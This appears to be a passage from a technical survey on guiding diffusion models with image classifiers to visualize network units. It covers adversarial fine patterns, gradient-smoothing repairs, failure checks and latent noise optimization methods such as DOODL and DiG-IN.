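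Ye and colleagues searched for settings that gave high classification accuracy, which is sensible for generating images of a class but creates a problem for visualization. For a hidden channel, there is usually no second network that can be used to check the image. For a class output there is one, but using it to select the settings favours images that both networks recognize, and may discard the peculiarities of the first network that a researcher wants to find.

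### Other evidence on class guidance

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Elucidating the Design Space of Classifier-Guided Diffusion Generation*, found repetition much less helpful. They guided an ImageNet diffusion model with an ordinary ResNet and obtained an FID of 7.17 with one pass per step, 7.06 with two and 7.14 with three. Adjusting the classifier and the guidance schedule lowered the FID to 5.19 without repetition.

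These figures contradict the TFG benchmark less directly than they seem to. Ma and colleagues used a diffusion model that already received the class label, so it would have drawn the right class without the ResNet, and the FID mostly shows how well the ResNet refined the images. Generating 10,000 images took 14.1 hours with one pass, 16.0 with two and 18.0 with three, but repeating the full sampling step would have nearly doubled the time for two. They may have repeated only the guidance calculation, without running the denoiser again to repair the image.

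The comparison of inputs is more helpful because it isolates the step that all these methods depend on. The FID was 8.61 when the ResNet was evaluated on the noisy image and 7.17 when it was evaluated on the predicted clean image. The classifier's confidence also matched its accuracy better on the predicted clean image.

More recent work tries to keep the guided image realistic. According to *ExpertGen* (2025), these methods use elaborate optimization to compensate for clean predictions that are still far from real images at most noise levels. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold*, try to fix this with a denoiser trained to output the clean image directly. This avoids the conversion from predicted noise, which magnifies errors at high noise levels. In their tests on fine-grained bird classes and style transfer, guided samples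 from such models stayed realistic most reliably.

This matters particularly because Lee and Lee argue that guidance must begin at the earliest, noisiest steps to work, while Yu and colleagues thought it could achieve little there. Both may be right about the models they used, since a noise-predicting model gives the classifier an especially bad picture at that stage, but predicting the image directly doesn't remove the blur.

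In *Temporal Alignment Guidance*, Park, Jung and colleagues (2025) add a correction to the sampler instead. They train a small network to estimate the noise level of $x_t$ from the image alone. If guidance has pushed $x_t$ away from what images at level $t$ normally look like, the estimate tends to be wrong, and the gradient of the log-probability of the correct level points back toward such images. The method needs one extra network per diffusion model, not one per unit, and leaves the classifier unchanged.

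To test the correction, they disturbed the sampler with random noise. The correction lowered the FID from 193.6 to 120.9 at a noise strength of 0.1, but only from 410.1 to 361.2 at 0.3, so it helps moderately damaged samples more than badly damaged ones. It also improved the example images guided towards an ImageNet worm class. A standard alternative, extra score-following steps at the same noise level, did little under guidance and sometimes made the images worse. Self-recurrence may have a similar limit, because it also relies on a denoiser that becomes unreliable once the image has drifted too far. *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* nonetheless adds repetition to universal guidance, FreeDoM and manifold preserving guidance in its comparisons, to improve their performance.

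### Using universal guidance to visualize a unit

Backward guidance is the most tempting part of the method for visualization and also the riskiest. Its inner loop runs gradient ascent directly on pixels, starting from the predicted clean image. A few steps can greatly raise the activation with little computation, for the same reason that a search over pixels finds an unrecognizable image that the classifier labels a bell pepper.

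The losses Bansal and colleagues use have a limit, since a detector can't do better than match the requested boxes. A logit or feature activation has no such limit, and more steps will nearly always increase it. The earlier objective with a target activation $m$ is safer, because the loop stops increasing the activation once it reaches $m$.

Whether an adversarial pattern survives depends on when the loop adds it. A small change $\delta$ to the noisy image $x_{t-1}$ moves the next predicted clean image by $J_{t-1}\delta$. The same Jacobian filters forward guidance, so backward guidance avoids the filter only until the next denoising step. Early in sampling, that step removes nearly all of a fine pattern. At the last step, the loop adds the whole of $\Delta$ to the image, and no later denoising filters it.

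One precaution is therefore to stop the backward guidance steps, and preferably the forward ones too, before sampling ends. On the 1000-step schedule, stopping at $\bar\alpha_t = 0.99$ leaves about 27 unguided steps. In the earlier checkerboard example, DDPM would then keep over 99% of a smooth change present in the noisy image but only about 1% of the checkerboard. DDIM would keep about 10% of the checkerboard, so DDPM, the stochastic sampler, removes it better. Real image distributions aren't Gaussian, so these percentages may not carry over to them, and the unguided steps can also remove a fine texture that the unit does respond to.

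Comparing the unit's activation before and after those unguided steps is therefore a useful version of the blur test suggested for EnergyDPS. If the activation doesn't drop, the unit probably responds to something likely under the diffusion model. A researcher can run the same check on a finished image by adding a little noise and denoising without guidance.

Even a clean run can show only what the diffusion model can generate. In *GUIDE*, Cywiński, Deja and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion model only on goldfish and tiger sharks, then applied forward guidance with a classifier that covered all the ImageNet classes. They guided each image towards one of the two fish and, at equal strength, towards a class absent from the diffusion model's training data. Every image still showed a fish, but the fish took on the oblong shape of a baguette, or had hay or snow behind it.

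Both the prior and the guidance towards the fish class contributed to this. But someone who saw only the oblong goldfish would learn little about the classifier's "baguette" output beyond a preference for a certain shape and colour. The same problem can occur, less visibly, with any unit whose preferred image is rare or missing in the diffusion model's training data. Repeating the visualization with a second diffusion model, trained on different images, helps separate what the unit prefers from what the first model could generate.

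## Why an ordinary classifier's gradient misleads the sampler, and the repairs

The guidance had a visible effect on the oblong goldfish. With an ordinary classifier, the objective can also reach its target while the visible content hardly changes, as with the ladybug that a Swin transformer classified as a weevil. Any coupling that keeps the original classifier can fail this way because it follows that classifier's gradient.

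Shen, Jiang and colleagues recorded one such failure step by step in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*. They used a ResNet-50 trained only on clean photographs to guide an ImageNet diffusion model towards "indigo bird", and plotted the classifier's loss during sampling. For comparison, they measured the loss on 100 real photographs of the class. In a successful run, the loss oscillated while the image was noisy and then fell quickly. The loss also ended low in a failed run, so you can't tell from the loss curve whether the picture contains the bird.

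They also prove that, under some smoothness conditions, each guidance step lowers the loss by at least a fraction proportional to the square of the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma_t$, the covariance of the clean images still possible at that step. Photographs hardly vary along some fine patterns, so this eigenvalue is close to zero and the theorem guarantees almost no progress. The guarantee also covers only the loss, not what the picture contains.

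### How faint patterns get past the denoiser

The denoiser's Jacobian weakens the classifier's gradient along directions in which natural images barely differ, but there are so many of these directions that their small contributions add up.

Suppose the prior is Gaussian, with independent directions $i$ of variance $v_i$, and the objective is linear, $s(x)=\sum_i c_i x_i$. The tilted distribution moves the mean along direction $i$ by $\beta c_i v_i$, so the mean activation rises by

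$$\beta \sum_i c_i^2\, v_i .$$

Suppose one direction is a visible change of shape with variance 1, and 100,000 others are fine patterns with variance 0.0001 each. If the classifier has the same sensitivity $c$ to every direction, the shape contributes $\beta c^2$ to the rise in activation and the fine patterns together contribute $10\beta c^2$. The fine patterns therefore account for about 91% of the rise, although the combined change in them is about 3% as long as the change of shape. A researcher who tunes $\beta$ to reach a fixed activation gets one eleventh of the visible change that a classifier insensitive to the fine patterns would produce.

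This calculation assumes a perfect denoiser, and plug-in guidance is exact for a linear objective and a Gaussian prior, so improving the denoiser or the guidance approximation would not help here. Reducing the classifier's sensitivity to the fine patterns would help. If it were ten times less sensitive to them, the shape would supply 91% of the rise. Several of the repairs below aim to reduce this sensitivity.

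In real samplers, some of the misleading gradient still gets through, because the denoiser filters it less as the noise falls and also makes errors. In a toy problem, Lee and Lee placed two crossing lines in a space of up to 512 dimensions. They trained two small networks, identical except that one predicted the noise and the other the clean point, and guided both with a classifier. In 512 dimensions, 93.3% of the samples from the network that predicted the clean point stayed near the lines, compared with 0.5% for the network that predicted noise. The gap probably exaggerates the effect of guidance, because a network with 256 hidden units has little capacity to predict 512 independent noise values even without guidance.

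### Why training on noise helps

Noise hides fine patterns, so a noise-aware classifier can't learn to rely on them. Shen and colleagues support this with a bound. Take a loss $\ell$ whose size never exceeds $C$, and average it over Gaussian noise:

$$\hat\ell(x) = \mathbb E_{\xi\sim\mathcal N(0,I)}\big[\ell(x+\sigma\xi)\big].$$

However erratic $\ell$ is, $\hat\ell$ changes by at most $\sqrt{2/\pi}\;C/\sigma$ per unit of distance. For $C=1$ this limit is about 0.8 at $\sigma=1$ and 80 at $\sigma=0.01$, so the protection fades as the image becomes clean. (The paper also bounds how fast the gradient changes. It prints $2C/\sigma$, but the integral in its proof gives $2C/\sigma^2$.)

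The bound explains the effect but does not quite prove it, because a noise-aware classifier is a separately trained network rather than an average of this kind. Logits and log-probabilities also have no fixed maximum size.

Shen and colleagues also ran a more direct experiment, taking 1,000 gradient steps from a random background towards "cock" and "goldfinch" with several classifiers and no diffusion model. The accumulated gradients of the noise-aware classifier resembled the birds, while those of the ordinary ResNet-50 were unrecognizable. An adversarially trained classifier produced the most vivid birds. The experiment covered only two classes, but it suggests that noise training reduces the problem without removing it.

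Neither kind of retraining is an option when the goal is to study the original network. *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (2025) claims that no earlier paper had specifically tackled non-robust classifiers without training a special classifier or diffusion model. That claim omits the augmentation method Shen and colleagues published the year before, but few experiments do test the repairs one at a time.

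### Averaging the gradient over altered copies

The simplest repair replaces the classifier objective with its average over $K$ altered copies of the image,

$$\bar s(x) = \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K} s\big(T_k(x)+\sigma\xi_k\big),$$

where each $T_k$ is a random crop or another transformation and each $\xi_k$ is fresh noise. A fine pattern usually depends on exact alignment with the network's pixel grid. Cropping and resizing disturb that alignment, so the fine parts of the $K$ gradients tend to cancel, while the parts that change the object's shape or colour tend to agree.

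*DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) uses this averaging while optimizing the inputs to a whole sampling run. Its example is the gradient of a vision transformer's "goldfinch" probability on a photograph of a house finch. Without averaging, the gradient is noisy and doesn't concentrate on the bird. Averaging over crops moves it onto the bird, and adding a little noise concentrates it further, but at a noise level of 0.5 the gradient becomes too coarse to use. The paper's experiments on disagreements between classifiers use 16 crops and a noise level of 0.05.

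This is a single photograph, and a gradient located on the bird can still point towards an adversarial texture rather than a goldfinch's plumage. The example with 100,000 fine patterns gives a rough idea of how much averaging over crops could help. If the fine parts of the gradient were unrelated from crop to crop, using 16 crops would reduce their share of the rise in $\bar s$ from 91% to 38%. Real crops overlap, so the fine parts probably cancel less than this, although drawing new crops at every step continues the averaging over time.

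Shen and colleagues chose transformations over pure noise because averaging out noise in so many dimensions would take impractically many copies. They shift, resize and recolour the predicted clean image and erase patches of it. With ten such transformations, the accumulated gradients of the ordinary ResNet-50 began to show the target's colour and shape. Their smoothness proof covers only random changes added to the image independently of its content. The changes made by shifts and crops depend on that content, so only experiments support their use.

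Augmentation adds little time because the augmented copies share one pass through the denoiser. With an ImageNet diffusion model guided by CLIP, a sampling step took 0.541 seconds without augmentation, 0.571 with ten copies and 0.625 with thirty. A larger classifier would add more time.

They guided the ImageNet model with one version of CLIP and used a larger version to score how well the images matched their prompts. Their method scored 27.7, against 25.9 for FreeDoM and 25.7 for universal guidance. But their method combined augmentation with a new step size, so the scores don't show how much the augmentation contributed.

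### Smoothing and calibrating the classifier

Ma and colleagues changed the classifier's internals instead of its input. They started from calibration, which is how closely a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy. Of the images that a calibrated classifier labels with 80% confidence, 80% are labeled correctly. They averaged the calibration error over the sampling steps and compared it with the FID of the guided images.

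| Guiding classifier | Calibration error | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Noise-aware classifier | 0.51 | 8.27 |
| Ordinary ResNet | 0.35 | 7.17 |
| Ordinary ResNet, then noise-aware for the last 50 of 250 steps | 0.28 | 6.94 |

The noise-aware classifier was better calibrated only near the end of sampling. This is consistent with the gradient experiment with the birds, because calibration concerns probabilities and guidance uses their gradients. A classifier that ignored the image and always reported each class's overall frequency would be perfectly calibrated, but its gradient would be zero. The theorem that Ma and colleagues offer in support requires the estimated function to be smooth and close to the true one, which is a much stronger requirement than calibration.

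Their first change was to make the network smoother without retraining it. An ordinary ResNet passes its intermediate values through $\max(0,u)$, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1. They replaced this with

$$\mathrm{softplus}_b(u) = \frac1b\log\big(1+e^{bu}\big),$$

whose slope changes gradually. At $b=3$, the calibration error fell from 0.34 to 0.07 and the FID from 7.17 to 6.61. This was the smoothest setting they tried, so an even smaller $b$ might do better.

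Softplus helps when visualizing a hidden unit because it gives a switched-off unit a small gradient for the search to follow, whereas the original function gives none. Its serious drawback is that it also changes the network's values. At $u=0$ with $b=3$, it returns 0.23 instead of 0. These shifts accumulate through every layer, so a feature defined by the original network may behave differently in the altered one.

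### Saturated probabilities and the return to logits

The log-probability avoids the tiny gradient that a plain probability has at the start, but its gradient vanishes once the classifier is nearly certain. Ma and colleagues observed this while generating images of dogs, when the gradient image faded over the last 50 of the 250 steps.

Their remedy puts a separate temperature on the rival classes. With logits $a_i$ and target class $y$, the objective becomes

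$$a_y - \log\sum_i e^{\tau a_i},$$

which is the log-probability at $\tau=1$ and, apart from a constant, the plain logit at $\tau=0$. Suppose the target has a probability of 99% and 999 rivals share the rest equally. At $\tau=1$, the target logit's gradient enters with a weight of 0.01. At $\tau=0.5$ its weight is 0.88, so the guidance keeps pushing.

Lowering $\tau$ from 1 to 0.5 reduced the FID from 6.20 to 5.27, and the dog's outline stayed visible in the gradient to the end. At $\tau=0.3$ the FID was 5.30, so penalizing the rival classes to some degree still seems useful. Using the target logit alone can raise the rivals' logits too, as with the two antelopes.

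With all the changes combined, guidance from a ResNet-101 gave an FID of 2.19 on 50,000 generated images at 128 by 128 pixels, compared with 5.91 for the unguided diffusion model and 2.97 for guidance from a noise-aware classifier. Image quality improved substantially, but the diffusion model already received the class label, so these results don't show that the same changes would make an unlabelled unit's preferred content appear.

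Keeping the gradient strong until the end also carries a risk, because fine patterns pass through the denoiser most easily in the last steps. Ma and colleagues apply the gradient with respect to the predicted clean image without the denoiser's Jacobian, so even their early steps don't filter out these patterns. For visualization, a log-probability may be safer than a logit, because its gradient fades once the classifier is certain, while a logit can still be increased.

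### Clipping, pooling and caps

Gradient clipping limits the size of a single update. In its usual form, it shortens any gradient longer than a threshold $c$ and leaves its direction alone:

$$g \leftarrow g\cdot\min\!\left(1, \frac{c}{\|g\|}\right).$$

Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein list a gradient clipping value of 0.05, but the right value depends on the units of the objective. Clipping can prevent one extreme gradient from ruining an image, but shortening an adversarial gradient doesn't stop it from being adversarial. Their optimizer, Adam, already rescales gradients by their recent size, so clipping mainly affects occasional spikes.

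The step size that Shen and colleagues combined with augmentation also leaves the objective unchanged. It multiplies the gradient by $\eta\,\|\epsilon_\theta\|/\|g\|^2$, following Polyak's rule for speeding up gradient descent. In one example with 50 DDIM steps, the unguided model mostly generated faces turned to the right. FreeDoM failed to produce faces turned to the left, and the new step size succeeded. But the update has length $\eta\,\|\epsilon_\theta\|/\|g\|$, which grows as the gradient shrinks. If a unit barely responds to the current image, the update would be very large and in a nearly arbitrary direction, so its length needs an upper limit before anyone uses this rule on rare features.

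Another repair that changes only the sampler is to repeat each sampling step. Shen and colleagues prove that the fresh noise brings the distribution of guided images back towards the natural one. But the guaranteed correction depends on the length of the noisy image and is effectively zero for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, so the experiments support repetition better than the proof does.

For a channel or a sparse autoencoder feature, the network computes a whole map of activations $a_u$, one for each position $u$, and the researcher has to reduce it to one number. A mix of the maximum and the mean is

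$$s = \lambda\max_u a_u + (1-\lambda)\,\frac1n\sum_{u=1}^{n} a_u .$$

If the objective uses only the maximum, one small patch can satisfy it, and the position that receives the gradient may jump from step to step. Using only the mean rewards repeating the pattern everywhere, including as a faint texture across the background. Mixing the two with $\lambda=0.5$ on a 16 by 16 map gives the strongest position a weight of 0.502 and every other position 0.002, so the others still have some influence. Zhou and colleagues also used a mixed score for their DINOv3 features. Since $\lambda$ is part of the objective, activations computed with different values of it are not comparable.

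Switching guidance off above a cap $m$ is the same as replacing $s$ with $\min(s,m)$, whose gradient is zero above $m$. This keeps guidance from driving the image toward extreme activations, where adversarial patterns tend to accumulate. But a faint adversarial pattern can also raise the activation to the cap, switching guidance off before any visible content has formed. If later denoising removes the pattern, the activation falls below $m$ and guidance resumes. A cap should therefore work better early in a stochastic run, when denoising steps remain, than at the last step.

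### Whether a smoothed classifier is still the same classifier

One objection to these repairs is that a researcher who smooths the classifier visualizes the smoothed version instead of the original. The original network responds to faint patterns, so suppressing them hides part of its behaviour. How much this matters depends on what each repair changes.

| Repair | What it changes | New objective? |
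|---|---|---|
| Averaging over crops and noise | Averages the unit over altered images | Yes |
| Softplus | Changes the function computed in every layer | Yes |
| Logit or lower rival temperature | Changes how much rival classes count | Yes |
| Pooling by maximum and mean | Defines the number read from an activation map | Yes |
| Cap on the activation | Ignores any activation above the cap | Yes |
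| Clipping, Polyak step size, guidance schedule | Changes the size of the updates | No |
| Repeated sampling steps | Gives the denoiser more chances to correct the image | No |

The repairs in the last two rows can still affect the result. With different step sizes, an optimizer may reach a different peak, and a guided sampler draws from a different distribution because the size of the push acts as the effective $\beta$.

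The objection is much weaker if the modified objective is used only to find images and the original network then evaluates them. If an image found with $\bar s$ also gives a high value of the original $s$, the original unit responds to that image. The unit may still respond more strongly to something the modified search avoided. Reporting both $s$ and $\bar s$ for images made with and without averaging would reveal this. A much higher $s$ without averaging suggests a strong response to patterns that the transformations destroy.

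The transformations also have to suit the unit. Random recolouring interferes with a colour detector, crops can remove the border that a position-sensitive channel responds to, and added noise can hide the fine texture that another channel detects. Averaging over mild crops is a reasonable default because photographs vary in framing. Softplus is harder to justify for internal units. Using a robust classifier's gradient, described with the counterfactual experiments, is even harder to justify because it brings in features from another network.

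### Detecting the failure

The most common check scores the finished image with a second classifier that the guidance did not use. This catches patterns that score well only because of one network's peculiarities, but two classifiers trained on similar photographs can share a weakness. Shen and colleagues' test, for instance, used two closely related versions of CLIP.

Lee and Lee show that a second classifier can miss differences from real photographs that FID measures. They guided diffusion models towards 143 bird species with one classifier, scored the results with another, and computed the FID between the guided images and real photographs of those species. Under strong guidance, a diffusion model that predicts noise had higher accuracy than one that predicts the clean image (29.6% against 26.0%) but a worse FID (36.7 against 30.6).

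They describe such successes as similar to adversarial examples, but their own measurements suggest another cause. The noise-predicting model had the highest precision, meaning more of its images resembled real ones, but lower recall, meaning they covered less of the real variety. Its pictures repeated a few poses and dark backgrounds. A high FID can therefore come from repetitive images as well as unnatural ones, and precision and recall help distinguish the two causes.

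Their sweep over guidance strengths is more useful for finding where guidance starts to make the images worse. For PixelFlow, another of their diffusion models, the FID against real birds fell from 44.1 without classifier guidance to 36.2 at a moderate strength, then rose to 47.7 at a high one. Accuracy kept rising with guidance strength, so a single run at the high setting would have looked like a success if judged by accuracy. Of the 17 recent papers they surveyed, 15 reported no measure that could reveal this decline in image quality. But the method needs thousands of generated images and real photographs of the target, and an unlabelled unit has no such set of photographs.

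The blur test suggested for EnergyDPS works for any unit and with other random changes. It measures the average fraction of the activation that remains after the finished image is shifted, cropped, blurred or slightly noised. Real photographs also lose some activation under these changes, so the generated image should be compared with photographs that excite the unit about as strongly. If the photographs keep 80% of their activation and the generated image keeps 20%, much of the generated image's activation probably comes from a fragile pattern. The test should use changes that the search did not average over, because the search has already selected images that withstand the ones it did. A low result isn't conclusive for a unit that detects fine texture, which is another reason to include the photographs.

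Human labels directly test what is visible in an image. People should name what they see without knowing the target, because someone who expects a weevil may find one in an ambiguous texture. In their user study of counterfactual images, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein asked whether each image showed meaningful features of the target class. Raters said yes 81.3% of the time for the new method and 63.7% for the earlier method with the robust classifier. Even with the better method, they answered no almost a fifth of the time, although the images had been optimized for the target class.

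They also tested some of their findings on real photographs. Their generated images suggested that a CLIP classifier labels plain waffles as "waffle iron" and stone arch bridges as "steel arch bridge". They searched a large collection of photographs for waffles and arch bridges, and found real images that the classifier mislabeled in the same way. A real photograph can't contain a pattern that the guidance added, so this confirms that the classifier responds to the visible content.

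## Optimizing the starting noise and conditioning through the whole sampler

Plug-in and universal guidance evaluate the classifier on a prediction of the finished image, and early in sampling that prediction is blurry. Latent optimization instead runs a deterministic sampler to the end, evaluates the classifier on the finished image and backpropagates through every sampling step to the starting noise. It then changes the noise slightly and runs the sampler again.

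Under DDIM the finished image is a differentiable function $G(x_T,c)$ of the starting noise and the conditioning, so the search is simply

$$\max_{x_T}\; s\big(G(x_T,c)\big).$$

For a latent diffusion model, $G$ includes the decoder. The gradient is exact for this function because the classifier receives the same image the researcher will see.

### What the sampler does to the gradient

Write $J$ for the matrix of derivatives of the finished image with respect to the starting noise. A gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the noise by $\eta J^\top\nabla_x s$ and the image, to first order, by

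$$\eta\, J J^\top \nabla_x s .$$

*D-Flow* (Ben-Hamu, Puny and colleagues, 2024) derives $J$ for a perfectly trained model. It is a product with one factor per sampling step, and each factor contains $\Sigma_t$, the covariance of the clean images still possible at that step. The gradient therefore passes through all of these factors in turn, which filter it repeatedly, whereas in plug-in guidance it passes through only one.

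A Gaussian prior shows the combined effect. If natural images have variance $v_i$ along direction $i$, a deterministic sampler with small steps turns a noise value $z_i$ into $\sqrt{v_i}\,z_i$. One gradient step on the noise then moves the image along that direction by $\eta v_i$ times the classifier's gradient. In the earlier example, a smooth change of shape had variance 1 and a fine checkerboard had variance 0.0001, so the image now moves 10,000 times as far along the shape direction for the same gradient. With plug-in guidance, that ratio was 5,000 at $\bar\alpha = 0.5$ and 2 at the last step. Latent optimization avoids this drop because it makes all its changes before denoising starts.

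The filter still lets through many faint patterns at once. In this example, the image moves in the same direction as the mean of the tilted distribution, so the 100,000 fine patterns from the earlier calculation again account for about 91% of the rise in activation. An exact gradient removes the plug-in error but does not change the classifier's sensitivity to faint patterns.

The example also suggests when to stop. Suppose a linear objective is scaled so that its standard deviation on ordinary images is 1. If every search moves its starting noise the same distance $\beta$ along the gradient, the finished images are exact samples from the tilted distribution with that $\beta$. If every search runs until it reaches one fixed activation, the samples all have that activation but still vary in all other directions. Real objectives aren't linear, but this is a reason to prefer a few updates from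 each of many random starts over many updates from one.

### Fitting fifty steps into memory

Backpropagation through the sampler normally requires storing all the denoiser's intermediate values at every sampling step. Wallace, Gokul and colleagues (2023) estimate in *End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance* that this takes nearly a terabyte of memory for 50 steps of a large image model.

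Gradient checkpointing avoids most of this memory use by storing only the noisy latent at each step. During the backward pass, the program reruns the denoiser one step at a time to recover the intermediate values, computes that step's gradient and discards the values. Fifty Stable Diffusion latents take about 3 megabytes, so the peak memory is roughly that of backpropagating through a single step. This requires one extra forward pass per step, as Novack, McAuley and colleagues (2024) explain in *DITTO* for a model that generates music.

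Wallace and colleagues decided against checkpointing because, at constant memory, it would multiply the cost of a backward pass by the number of steps. That holds only if the program can't store even the latents. They chose an invertible sampler instead, so that the program can recompute each latent from the one after it. DDIM is exactly invertible only in the limit of infinitely small steps. *EDICT* (2022) achieves exact inversion by running two copies, $x$ and $y$, from the same starting noise:

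$$
\begin{aligned}
x' &= a_t x_t + b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(y_t,t), & y' &= a_t y_t + b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x',t),\\
x_{t-1} &= p\,x' + (1-p)\,y', & y_{t-1} &= p\,y' + (1-p)\,x_{t-1}.
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $a_t$ and $b_t$ are the coefficients of an ordinary DDIM step. The first line changes each copy by an amount that depends only on the other copy, so the program can recompute that amount and subtract it. The second line mixes the copies to keep them from drifting apart and distorting the images.

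Each mixing step shrinks the difference between the copies to $p^2$ times its previous size. Undoing the mixing enlarges the difference again, along with any rounding error. At DOODL's setting of $p=0.93$, the enlargement over 50 steps is a factor of about 1,400, which is tolerable in 32-bit arithmetic but could spoil the recovery in 16-bit.

Later work on invertible samplers criticizes EDICT. *Exact Diffusion Inversion via Bi-directional Integration Approximation* (2023) notes that EDICT needs twice as many denoiser evaluations as DDIM. *Rex* (2025) cites a proof that the error in each step shrinks only in proportion to the step size, so taking more, smaller steps doesn't reduce the total error. It also calls EDICT generally unsuitable in practice.

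A direct comparison also favours checkpointing. Novack and colleagues used checkpointed DDIM and the EDICT-based method to control the loudness of generated music over 20 sampling steps. Each update took 1.9 seconds and 5.0 GB with checkpointed DDIM, against 4.2 seconds and 8.3 GB with the EDICT-based method. Both converged in about the same number of updates, 44 and 49. Checkpointing also works for images. Tang, Peng and colleagues used it to run 50 steps of Stable Diffusion in under 15 GB in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (2024).

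The remaining option is to shorten the sampler. Distillation trains a new model to reproduce in one or a few steps what the original does in many. *ReNO* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2024) optimizes the noise of one-step models, which also avoids the long product of derivatives that can make gradients explode or vanish. But a distilled model has its own distribution of images, so using one changes the prior.

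### DOODL step by step

Wallace and colleagues call their method Direct Optimization of Diffusion Latents, or DOODL. They ran it on Stable Diffusion 1.4 as follows.

1. Draw the starting noise $x_T$ and copy it to $y_T$.
2. Run 50 EDICT steps and decode the two finished images.
3. Average the loss over 16 random crops of each image.
4. Backpropagate to the starting noise, clip every component of the gradient to at most 0.001 in size, and add 0.9 times the previous update.
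5. Apply this update, together with fresh random noise of standard deviation 0.01.
6. Average the two copies of the starting noise and rescale the result to the length of the original draw.

Step 6 appears in the paper's text but not in its algorithm box, so anyone who implements the box alone will leave it out.

The random noise in step 5 is surprisingly strong compared with the gradient. With clipping and momentum, the gradient can move a component by at most 0.01 per update, which equals the standard deviation of the noise. Over many updates, the gradient still has the larger effect if its direction stays consistent, because the noise partly cancels itself out.

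### How much the length of the noise constrains

The starting noise for Stable Diffusion has $4 \times 64 \times 64 = 16{,}384$ independent standard normal values. Its length is therefore almost always close to $\sqrt{16384}=128$, with a standard deviation of 0.7. This means that noise vectors lie near the surface of a sphere of radius 128, as do the denoiser's training examples at the highest noise level.

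In the Gaussian example, doubling the length of the noise doubles every difference from the average image, which exaggerates contrast. As the length shrinks towards zero, the output approaches the average image. Real denoisers also make larger errors on inputs unlike their training data, which Tang and colleagues identify as a main cause of bad images in noise optimization.

The obvious penalty, the squared length of the noise, is therefore a poor choice. It pulls the search towards zero, the counterpart of the flat grey image described earlier. Ben-Hamu and colleagues instead use the log-density of the length itself, which, apart from a constant, is

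$$K(x_T) = (d-1)\log\|x_T\| - \tfrac12\|x_T\|^2,$$

where $d$ is the number of noise values. Its maximum is at $\|x_T\| = \sqrt{d-1}$. (Their paper prints this expression as a penalty to minimize, which has the sign reversed. *ReNO* adds it to the objective, as it should be.) DOODL's rescaling has much the same effect without a weight to tune.

Keeping the noise vector at the right length is a weak safeguard, though. A vector of 16,384 ones has the right length, 128, but looks nothing like noise. In the Gaussian example with a linear objective, the best point on the sphere has an activation 128 standard deviations above the mean. Raising the activation to six standard deviations, already far beyond ordinary images, changes the length by only about 0.14. Neither rescaling nor $K$ would prevent over-optimization here, so the number of updates has to be limited.

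### DOODL against one-step guidance

Wallace and colleagues compared DOODL with plug-in guidance, which they call one-step guidance, on categories that Stable Diffusion draws badly. Classifiers for bird species, dog breeds and aircraft models provided the loss. For each class, they measured the change in Fréchet Inception Distance to real photographs relative to the unguided images (negative is better).

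| Classes | DOODL | One-step guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | −3.2% | +6.1% |
| Dogs | −5.3% | +0.27% |
| Aircraft | −0.4% | +13.7% |

DOODL did better on all three, but its improvements are small and the measurement is noisy, because it used only four random seeds and a reliable FID usually takes thousands of images. The strengths also differed, 0.05 for DOODL and 5 for one-step guidance, without any attempt to match the activations. One-step guidance may have done worse simply because its setting damaged the images.

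Wallace and colleagues suggest that DOODL gained least on aircraft because aircraft models differ in subtle structure and offer few textural cues. If so, in visualization the search would reveal a unit's preferred colours and textures more readily than its preferred shapes.

In another test, the objective was the similarity between CLIP's encodings of the generated image and of a photograph of a particular dog. The prompt asked for a dog in a new setting, such as swimming or wearing sunglasses. Three people rated each of 96 images per method. A majority accepted 14% of DOODL's images as the same dog in the right setting, against 2% of the unguided images and 1% of those from one-step guidance. When a merely similar dog also counted, they accepted 52% of DOODL's images, 6% of the unguided images and 25% of those from one-step guidance. One-step guidance therefore made the dogs look more like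 the one in the photograph, but rarely enough to pass as the same dog. DOODL needed five times as many updates here as in the other experiments.

The advantage nearly disappeared when the objective was a network's rating of how attractive an image is. In 128 comparisons, people preferred DOODL's image 48% of the time and the one-step image 45% of the time. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that DOODL warps content more than one-step guidance does. A viewer of a visualization could easily mistake that warping for something the unit responds to strongly.

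Experiments with music give stronger evidence that the exact gradient matters for complicated objectives. When Novack and colleagues specified a melody, the generated notes matched it 82.6% of the time with checkpointed noise optimization, 81.6% with DOODL, and 31.5% with FreeDoM, which guides the predicted clean sample. FreeDoM did slightly better at a third task, imposing a repeating structure. DOODL's music fitted its text labels worse than the checkpointed method's did, which Novack and colleagues attribute to reward hacking, in which the search over-optimizes its target at the expense of everything else.

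### DiG-IN: changing the prompt as well as the noise

*DiG-IN*, by Augustin and colleagues, applies the same idea specifically to the study of image classifiers. It uses checkpointed DDIM and optimizes more than the starting noise. Stable Diffusion combines a prediction conditioned on the prompt with one conditioned on an empty prompt, and DiG-IN gives every sampling step its own adjustable copy of both encodings:

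$$\max_{z_T,\;C_1,\dots,C_T,\;\varnothing_1,\dots,\varnothing_T}\; s\Big(D\big(z_0(z_T, C_1,\dots,C_T, \varnothing_1,\dots,\varnothing_T)\big)\Big).$$

Here $C_t$ is the prompt encoding at step $t$, $\varnothing_t$ is the encoding of the empty prompt, and $D$ is the decoder.

1. Draw the noise $z_T$, encode a starting prompt and copy the encodings to every step.
2. Run the DDIM steps, decode the image and evaluate the objective, averaged over noisy crops.
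3. Backpropagate to the noise and to all the encodings.
4. Update everything with Adam and return to step 2.

To compare classifiers, Augustin and colleagues used 25 DDIM steps, a guidance weight of 3 and only 15 updates. The step size was 0.025 for the encodings and 0.00025 for the noise.

That hundredfold difference means the noise barely moves. Adam changes each number by roughly its step size per update, so 15 updates change a noise value by at most about 0.004 and move the whole noise vector by about 0.5. In the linear Gaussian example, a move that size could raise the activation by at most half a standard deviation, so nearly all the optimization must happen in the encodings. The small movement also explains why DiG-IN needs no constraint on the noise's length.

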